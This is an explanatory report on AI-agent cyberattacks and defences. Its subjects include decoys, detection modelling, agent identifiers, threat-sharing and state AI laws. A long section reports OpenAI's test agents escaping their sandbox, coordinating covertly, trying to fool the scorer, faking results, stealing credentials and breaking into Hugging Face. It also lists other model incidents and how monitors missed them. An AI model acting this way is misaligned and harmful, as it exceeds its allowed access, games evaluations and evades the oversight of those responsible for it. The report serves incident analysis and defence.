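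A third design, described in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), diverts suspected attackers from the real application to an isolated copy. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's code, plans fake pages and credentials, and marks risky parts of the application. A router monitors every visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or attacks a marked part, the router sends all of that visitor's later activity to the copy.

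| Decoy | Attacker | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSnare | Four models, three attempts each | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| AgentTrap | Eight programs, two models each | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| Isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Isolated copy (Roh and colleagues) | ARTEX with a DeepSeek model | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40, including nine without a valid run |

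The tests used different applications and different definitions of success, so the table can't show which decoy is best. Roh and colleagues have the strongest evidence that their decoy works on unfamiliar software. It reduced ARTEX's successes from 15 to none on 20 tasks that they had not used while designing it.

In about half the runs with decoys, ARTEX still found a working attack but used it on the copy. This protects the real system only if the router recognises the attacker in time. That was easy in the laboratory because all the attacker's requests came through one channel. A real attacker who switched internet addresses might look like a new visitor and reach the real application again.

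Dell'Omo and Voltani apply the same idea to industrial equipment. Their software sits in front of a controller and sends hostile agents to an imitation that accepts all their commands. None of 2,400 agents changed a setting on the simulated water-pumping system that the software protected. The software let 1,427 commands through, but the controller's own limits on safe values blocked them. Operators can set such limits without knowing whether a command came from an agent, a person or a faulty program.

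### Authorised testers trigger the same alarms

Even if fingerprinting identifies ARTEX, it can't show whether the system's owner has agreed to a test. Decoys have this problem too. An employee who opens a fake administrator's page has probably made a mistake, but a good tester will open it on purpose, as an attacker would.

An intruder's actions after getting in can provide some clues about whether it is a tester or a thief. A tester is supposed to stay within the agreed systems and, unlike a thief, has no reason to copy a whole customer database. But a defender who waits for this evidence may already have lost the data.

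Checking information that the intruder doesn't control is more reliable. Before a test begins, the organisation and the testers can agree on dates, systems, accounts and the internet addresses that the testers will use. Security staff can then compare an alert with that agreement and phone the tester if something doesn't match. A label in the traffic isn't enough, since the FBI has found attackers labelling their traffic as authorised. A verifiable agent identifier would be harder to fake.

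If nobody can quickly confirm that the activity is a test, the FBI's advice to isolate first and review afterwards makes sense here too, since a mistake delays a tester by only an hour or two.

Decoys can also spoil a legitimate test. If the router sends testers to an isolated copy, they may report that they broke into the application when they never touched the real one. Their reports may also contain planted material. ARTEX presented a fake secret as genuine in 30 of the 120 tasks in which Roh and colleagues used decoys. An organisation can avoid this by exempting its testers from the decoys. It can then run a second test with the decoys switched on to see whether the decoys work.

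### Decoys that strike back

Some decoys also act against the attacker. AgentTrap presents an API key as a requirement for privileged access, to trick an AI agent into sending the key it uses to reach its own model. This worked in 9 of 48 runs, all with the programs CAI and PentestAgent. The Claude models recognised the trick and refused. Another program, Strix, could not send its key because its attack tools ran in an isolated environment without access to it.

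Other researchers have built decoys that lead an agent to compromise the attacker's own computer, or that contain files which run the defender's code when the agent opens them. Pasquini and colleagues say such methods are not generally usable because they can count as hacking back.

Hacking laws in the United States and Europe generally forbid entering or damaging someone else's computer without permission, and being attacked first does not normally give a private company that permission. Running code on the attacker's machine clearly raises this problem, while a decoy that wastes an agent's time on the defender's own systems avoids it. Collecting an API key is less clear-cut because the agent sends it voluntarily, but using the key to log in to the attacker's account would be much harder to justify legally.

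A counterattack also has a good chance of hitting the wrong person. Attackers often work from other people's computers, so it could damage a hospital server that a criminal has hijacked. The API key may also be stolen, as in the French-speaking activist's campaign that Anthropic described. The machine could belong to an authorised tester whose work nobody had mentioned to the security team, or be in a country where the defender's government has no authority.

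A defender who receives a key can report it to the company that issued it instead of logging in. The company can find the key's account, check whether someone stole the key and disable it. This may end the attack as effectively as striking back, and it leaves the decision to a company that has the right to control the account.

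## How much does better detection help, and how can defenders share what they see?

A decoy detects only the intruders who touch it. To detect the rest, organisations depend on ordinary security software, which alerts security staff when it finds known signs of an attack or unusual behaviour.

### What ordinary security software looks for

Signature matching compares files and network traffic with records of earlier attacks, such as internet addresses, sequences of bytes and hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. It is fast, but it detects only what somebody has seen before, and changing one character in a program changes its hash. Some malware has long rewritten parts of itself with each infection, and language models make this easier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the example of PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program found by Google's researchers in 2025, which prompted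 Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the program's entire source code. Signatures were losing value anyway, because many attacks don't use malware. The security company CrowdStrike found that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 involved none, because the intruders used legitimate software already on the victim's systems.

Behavioural baselines can catch some of those intruders. The software learns what is normal for each account or machine and flags departures, such as an accountant's login being used to read source code. An agent can avoid detection by spreading out its actions so that none looks unusual enough to flag. Many companies also run their own agents for routine administration. These use the same tools and interfaces as an attacking agent, which makes normal behaviour harder to define.

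Endpoint detection and response software runs on individual computers and records which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. This lets it detect a suspicious sequence of steps even when each program is legitimate. It can also cut a computer off from the network. But it protects only the computers it is installed on, and its alerts are of little use if nobody reads them in time, which in the ShinyHunters cloud break-in meant within about three hours.

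In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues predicted that agents would be much harder to detect than conventional attackers. The NCSC found the autumn's tools noisy, so this hasn't clearly happened yet. The prediction is more convincing for attackers who take care to hide than for the criminals who currently use these tools.

### Why a small improvement can matter

An agent that fails can try something else, but every failure gives the defender another chance to notice it. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much these chances help the defender. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), first posted the paper in April 2025.

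The simplest version has no detection at all. A network has n layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and limits on what each account can do, and each layer fails against a given attack with probability p. One attack gets through every layer with probability pⁿ. If N attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. If the number of attacks grew 200,000-fold, to a million, keeping the risk that low would take only two and a half times as many layers, or about 25.

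Lohn then considers attackers who learn. Once they break a layer of defense, it stays broken for them, so they can concentrate on the next. The defender no longer expects any layer to hold forever and relies on detecting the intruder before every layer is broken.

A simplified example shows how this works. An attacker gets past a layer with probability p on each try. After each failure, the defender notices and expels the attacker with probability d. If the defender notices nothing, the attacker tries again from the same position. The probability q of passing the layer is therefore the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of failing unnoticed and succeeding later:

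q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q

Solving for q gives:

q = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table shows the results for five layers when p is 10%. The last column uses Lohn's own formula, which differs slightly.

| Chance of catching the attacker after a failure | Attacker passes one layer | Attacker passes all five | All five, by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 65% | 64% |
| 5% | 69% | 16% | 10% |
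| 10% | 53% | 4% | 0.9% |

Even a defender who detects 10% of failed attempts has many chances to notice an attack, because the attacker fails nine times per layer on average.

Lohn's formula, (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p), assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of tries. In reality, some get lucky and break a layer quickly, and they are the most likely to escape notice. The difference is small for one attacker but large for many. In Lohn's main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes 20 tries on average to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each failure. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%, but allowing for luck raises it to about 99%.

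His broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Using about 22 layers instead of 15 would bring the risk back below 5%. Keeping 15 layers but doubling the detection rate to 10% would reduce the risk from 99% to about 1%.

### Detection has to lead to expulsion

In the model, defenders who notice an intruder remove it immediately and repair every layer it has broken. Suppose the attacker in the five-layer example, with a 10% detection rate, can mount up to ten campaigns, starting again each time the defender removes it. The attacker has about a 34% chance of eventually getting through if the defender repairs every broken layer between campaigns, and about a 94% chance if the broken layers stay broken. Changing one stolen password while leaving the other flaws in place is therefore much less useful than the table suggests.

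The layers also have to be independent. A stolen administrator's password may get an attacker through several at once, and five products that rely on the same list of signatures may all miss the same attack. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell one another which defences they have broken. That assumption may be too optimistic for agents that share a harness, since an update to the harness could pass a successful method to every user.

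The speed of attackers and defenders also matters. In another version of the model, defenders detect intruders at a rate λ, and each layer takes an attacker time τ to overcome. The chance of passing n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn). With five layers and λτ equal to 1, 0.7% of attacks succeed. If attackers double their speed and defenders don't, 8% succeed. If defenders also double their speed, the success rate returns to 0.7%, although faster attackers can attempt more attacks in the same time. Lohn points out that defenders can also slow attackers down, for instance by limiting file transfer speeds, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

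Lohn was more pessimistic in an op-ed published after the GTG-1002 campaign, warning that adaptive, large-scale attackers could break down layered defence, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). The two positions are compatible because the model shows that layers can hold under favourable conditions, which many organisations don't meet.

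### Using AI to sort alerts

Many security teams already receive more alerts than they can read. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% unreviewed. In some workplaces, up to 99% of alerts are false.

An alert helps expel an attacker only if someone reads it. If the software in the five-layer example flags 10% of failed tries but staff read only a third of the alerts, the real detection rate is about 3.3%, and the attacker's chance of success rises from 4% to about 27%. If an AI system could discard half the alerts without losing any real ones, the same staff could read about two-thirds of the rest, and the attacker's chance would fall to about 10%. These figures assume that staff pick alerts at random, so a good ranking would lower the attacker's chance further and a bad one could raise it.

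Early tests suggest such gains are possible. In a controlled test by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, analysts who used AI finished investigations 45% to 61% faster and were more accurate. In a simulated exercise with a system called CyberAlly, the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and the number of alerts that needed human review fell by half. A 90-minute response might interrupt an attack like the ShinyHunters case, which took three hours. However, few independent tests have taken place in working security centres.

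Using AI to sort alerts also gives attackers a new target. An intruder could hide instructions to dismiss the alert in a file name or login field that the model will read. If developers judge a system by how many alerts it removes, it may also learn to discard real ones. In the CyberAlly exercise, analysts initially checked every output and let the system handle routine decisions only after it had proved reliable.

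Power stations and water plants are harder to protect in this way. An attack, a faulty pump or a normal change in pressure may set off the same alarm, and blocking network traffic could interrupt the physical process. In one survey, only 26% of practitioners rated their tools highly effective at detecting threats to such systems. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want AI developers to test alert-sorting tools with the operators of these plants and give those operators early access to capable models, as Anthropic did for software makers in Project Glasswing.

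CrowdStrike, Microsoft and SentinelOne already sell AI tools that sort alerts, so an organisation can adopt this proposal without waiting for AI companies or governments to agree.

### Identifiers for legitimate agents

The same study proposes that operators of critical infrastructure require outside agents to carry an agent identifier, a verifiable credential that shows which agent is calling and who is responsible for it. The credential could also state which model the agent uses, what it has permission to do and which employee or other agent gave it the task. A registry would confirm that the credential is genuine and cancel it if something goes wrong.

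In the study's hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer. Its credential allows it only to submit claims, but it starts asking for patients' past records. The insurer blocks it and calls the hospital, which discovers that malicious text has hijacked the agent. Without the agent's identifier, the insurer might not have known whom to call or that the request exceeded what the agent was allowed to do.

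Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that most agents running on an attacker's own models won't carry identifiers, but identifiers would still help defenders decide which traffic to examine. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 automated visits a day, ten of them hostile, and no attacker has a valid identifier. If 90% of the legitimate agents carry one, about 1,000 visits remain unidentified, and roughly one in 100 of those is hostile. If only 20% carry one, about 8,000 remain, and roughly one in 800 is hostile. Identifiers therefore don't narrow the search much until most legitimate agents have them, although they could help trace a hijacked agent before then.

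An attacker might steal an agent's identifier or take over an agent that has one. Agents that work through an ordinary web browser can look like human visitors and may have no way to present a credential. Identifiers could make authorised penetration tests easier to recognise, but only if the target's owner registers the tester's agent in advance.

Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. Microsoft's Entra system can identify and monitor agents within an organisation, and Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets a website check who operates a visiting agent. But there are dozens of competing formats, and it is harder to verify what an agent is running or allowed to do than who operates it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend starting with finance and healthcare, where regulators could extend existing rules on identity. They also suggest grants or tax credits to help operators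 pay for the new software and record-keeping they would need.

In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) argue for records that also show how authority passes from one agent to another. These records would help investigators when one agent delegates part of a task to another and the second agent causes the damage. They could also reveal confidential business relationships, so the companies involved may not want to share every record.

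The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on common standards for AI agents. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), it promised to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is mainly meant to help businesses adopt agents with confidence, and detecting attackers would be a side benefit.

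*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, proposes applying existing identity standards to AI agents. The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with examples built from commercial products, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards*. The guide could help the industry settle on compatible formats, but using them would be voluntary.

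Work on agent identity is still at an early stage. Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) made NIST's case for stronger agent identity in August, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed with design principles in late October. Between the two, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping access tokens away from attackers. These matter because an attacker with a stolen credential could look like a trusted agent. The US government has not solved the problem for its own agents either. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that there was no unified identity system across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

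### A common format for warnings

Providers' threat reports vary in what they include and often appear months after an attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format that would name the exact model version, the harness, the jailbreak method and the attacker's tools. It would also define terms such as "degree of automation", so readers could compare a figure like Anthropic's 80 to 90% with another company's. Publishing the reports in a form that software can read would let security products use the information immediately.

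The proposed format would focus on behaviour that attackers can't easily change and give low priority to internet addresses and file hashes. An agent can switch addresses in seconds, but it still has to log in to use a stolen account.

This ranking makes sense for a skilled attacker, but goes too far for the attacks defenders are seeing now. The main complaint about Anthropic's GTG-1002 report was that it lacked such basic indicators. Addresses go out of date quickly, but even a small organisation can search its records for them. A description of an attacker's behaviour is more useful to a company with the staff or software to recognise it.

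Publishing details of an attack also helps attackers see how they were detected. A provider might warn known victims and other providers first, then publish the rest once those recipients have had time to act. An industry group could write the first version of a common format for sharing this information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the MCP standard, or the Frontier Model Forum, a smaller group of American AI developers. NIST or an international standards body could take over later. NIST has a general guide to sharing threat information, so the group would mainly need to add the parts specific to agents. Providers could use the format voluntarily, separately from any incident reports that state laws require.

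### An exchange for AI companies and cloud hosts

Defenders can't warn others about an attack until someone has recognised it, which is harder when several providers each see only part of it. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, splitting malicious coding tasks between Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 70B succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked alone. Both models are old, but the Mexican case shows that attackers also split tasks between models outside the laboratory.

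Under a proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, AI developers and cloud hosts would pool signs of attacks, warn victims and eventually coordinate shutdowns. For example, if two providers both saw suspicious requests aimed at the same water company, the exchange could link the requests. A cloud host might then find the machine running the harness, the software that directs the AI model.

A proposed template for sharing is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight online scams. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million. About 60% of the signals that members share are new to the recipient, which is good evidence that companies see different parts of the same problem. However, a fraudulent web address is much easier to share than a customer's conversation with an AI model.

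One possible model for faster detection is CRISP, a programme in which electricity companies install devices that send network data to a central team almost immediately. It covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. An equivalent for AI companies would have to monitor requests to models, and those requests can contain medical records or unreleased software.

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing. Companies could share only the target, time and type of attack, or use encryption that lets them find matches without revealing the underlying records. Such encryption exists but adds cost and complexity. Some providers will also have little to share. For example, the limited alerts that OpenAI receives under Private Safety Processing would not be enough to match an attack seen elsewhere.

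Competition is another problem, because the members would be rivals exchanging information about their customers. If every member closed an account because one provider had flagged it, a mistaken flag could also cost a legitimate penetration tester access to all the leading models at once. It would be safer for members to share evidence, decide separately whether to ban the customer, and offer an appeal. They would also need to know that sharing was legal. In May, Mittelsteadt and colleagues described the future of the main US law on the subject, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as uncertain.

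No existing group quite fits the role. The Frontier Model Forum shares information about AI security, but its membership rules exclude companies that only provide cloud services. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a national centre for sharing AI threats, which might be a starting point. Mittelsteadt and colleagues prefer an international exchange run by industry and want Congress to commission a detailed plan. They consider the United States the most natural sponsor.

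American sponsorship might make it harder to recruit some of the companies whose help would matter most. In the Zhuhai campaign, a warning from OpenAI could have helped DeepSeek stop the attacker's agent, but only if DeepSeek had joined the exchange and been willing to act. If the attacker had run the model on private hardware, no provider would have had anything to report.

### Organisations without a security team

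More warnings could easily make things worse for a small hospital or water company that can't keep up with the alerts it already gets. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that existing sharing schemes require time and expertise and often send out large amounts of data with little explanation. A common format helps such an organisation only if its security software or an outside contractor can use the warnings automatically.

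The exchange could help more directly because its members would take most of the necessary action themselves. If a provider closes the attacker's account or a cloud host shuts down the attacker's machine, the hospital may not have to do anything. If the attacker is already inside the hospital's network, the exchange should tell the hospital directly which account to disable and which machine to disconnect. Most small organisations would find this help more useful than access to the exchange's data.

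## What happened when OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face?

A warning helps only if the people who receive it act on it, whether they are AI developers or the victims of attacks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of test and let the run continue.

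### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Instead, agents left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and some got online.

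According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

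### The warnings OpenAI received

OpenAI's own reports give the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert flagged network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
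| 5 July | After the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
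| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because responders already knew that agents were communicating through an internal service and using it to reach other parts of the network. On 5 July staff reacted much more forcefully, but they treated the problem mainly as a flaw in one piece of software. They blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents found another route in about a day.

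OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. Different teams had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders in charge of the July response did not know how important it was.

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the intruders, went off because agents had started attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained full control of a research cluster.

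### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Each exercise required the agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw. Within hours of setting up the new board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and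 attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the scorer worked.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for answers online, but this motive overlapped with interest in the scorer. METR used AI to analyse 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check the AI's classifications carefully.

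Impossible exercises made cheating more attractive. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in.

Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. It believes the unauthorised messaging developed from training that taught models to cooperate through an approved tool.

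The agents also influenced one another. One paused because nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part. Only a handful of the 1,200 considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

The outside review is valuable because the three reviewers read about 1,300 agents' records, including their reasoning, rather than relying on OpenAI's account. But OpenAI chose the dates and questions and could remove non-public information. The reviewers had six days on site and could not run the research model. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models involved. METR found that its assessments often reflected the point of view of the agent being assessed, so its summaries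 may be too favorable to the agents.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI says the safeguards on the models it sells would have flagged the activity. In preliminary experiments, it repeated ExploitGym tests with the same harness and instructions as customers' agents. The models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky commands before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked.

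METR had no mandate to test these claims, but it thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The results are reassuring for OpenAI's customers, but the problem remains during testing, which requires switching the filters off.

Monitoring doesn't have this drawback, because it can raise an alarm without interfering with the exercise. OpenAI already had software that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their actions. But OpenAI had refined its monitoring methods with hindsight, and an alert would have helped only if staff had responded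 better than they did on 27 June.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has separated its research networks more strictly. It bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. It has one set of controls around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of machines, so a single flaw should not let an agent out. OpenAI is also adding decoys to its own systems to catch agents that stray.

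OpenAI now requires a model's reasoning to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and is working on automatic shutdown if nobody responds.

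The new rule reverses the approach of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new procedure should take about an hour, which would also have been fast enough on 19 July, when the agents began reading OpenAI's stored credentials two hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

OpenAI is changing its training too. It wants to reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and to train them to distrust instructions from other agents unless a person has authorised those instructions. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while OpenAI tested the new safeguards.

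Monitoring reasoning is probably the least dependable of these measures. AISI has since found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The network controls are therefore an important separate barrier, because they work regardless of what a model writes.

### Similar incidents

The attack on Hugging Face prompted other checks, and developers soon disclosed more cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious.

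In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two more incidents in tests run by outside organisations. The table leaves out the actions of Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's July test.

| Model | Why it had internet access | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI | AISI had allowed it | Used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services |
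| OpenAI models, tested by Irregular | Configuration error | Broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Configuration error | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Configuration error | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
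| Anthropic research model | Configuration error | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Configuration error | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Irregular, the firm that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, had built the test environments in all five cases of configuration error, so weaknesses at one supplier led to incidents for two developers. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

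OpenAI's agents also used public websites as message boards. On 5 September, after a report about a German site, the company acknowledged that the agents had appropriated wiki sites in this way (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The agents had shared tips there on cheating in OpenAI's tests, Fortune (2026) reported. Outside researchers then said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

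OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki case earlier because it classified the case as misalignment, meaning a model failed to follow human intentions. It treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident because of the effects on its own and others' systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI pointed out that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour. But an unauthorised message board had been part of the Hugging Face attack, so other companies had good reason to want early notice of such cases, whether or not the law required a report.

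The number of incidents is still unclear. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking OpenAI for a full list, citing an employee who told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while". METR has documented 44 cases involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases include faked results and other misconduct as well as escapes from test environments.

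### Rogue AI or careless people?

People made several of the choices that allowed the attack on Hugging Face. They gave persistent agents exercises that may have been impossible, left the reasoning monitors off and let the run continue after an alert. They then restarted the tests before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing. A different decision on 27 June or 7 July might have prevented the break-in.

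Carelessness doesn't explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody told them to target it, and many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time joined in anyway. The first signs of trouble came during ordinary work. On 8 May an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break into the package service. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research said in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) that cheating outside hacking tests suggested a deeper problem.

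Anthropic's revised view of its own incidents is further evidence that people were not solely to blame. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and appeared to believe that everything it found was simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, one of Anthropic's new reasoning monitors would have missed the incident.

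The agents were trying to pass a test, so calling them "rogue" is misleading if it suggests that they had turned against their developers or had ambitions of their own. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained faked command results, but the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, and they rarely tried to deceive people. Their behaviour was also partly a result of human choices, because OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the habits behind the attack.

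The two explanations suggest different remedies. Anthropic believes that properly isolating its test environments would have prevented its incidents, which is a good reason to fix containment first. But the OpenAI agents got past controls the company had tested, and the researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent a repeat. Training has not solved the problem either. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

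## What do the US state AI laws require?

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face within about a day of discovering it, but probably no state law required the company to tell the government. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically.

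### Who has to comply

The laws apply to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards this total, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, is above $500 million have extra duties. A cloud host or the maker of a harness such as ARTEX has no duties under these laws unless it also develops a frontier model.

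| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
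| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties apply only to large ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) give victims no right to sue under them. Both require large developers to register with the state and pay a share of the cost of running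 the scheme.

### Safety frameworks and cyberattacks

Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight.

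The frameworks only have to cover "catastrophic" risks, which leaves out most hacking. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and the attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. A developer could therefore comply without explaining how it would stop a customer from stealing data from 40 companies, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did.

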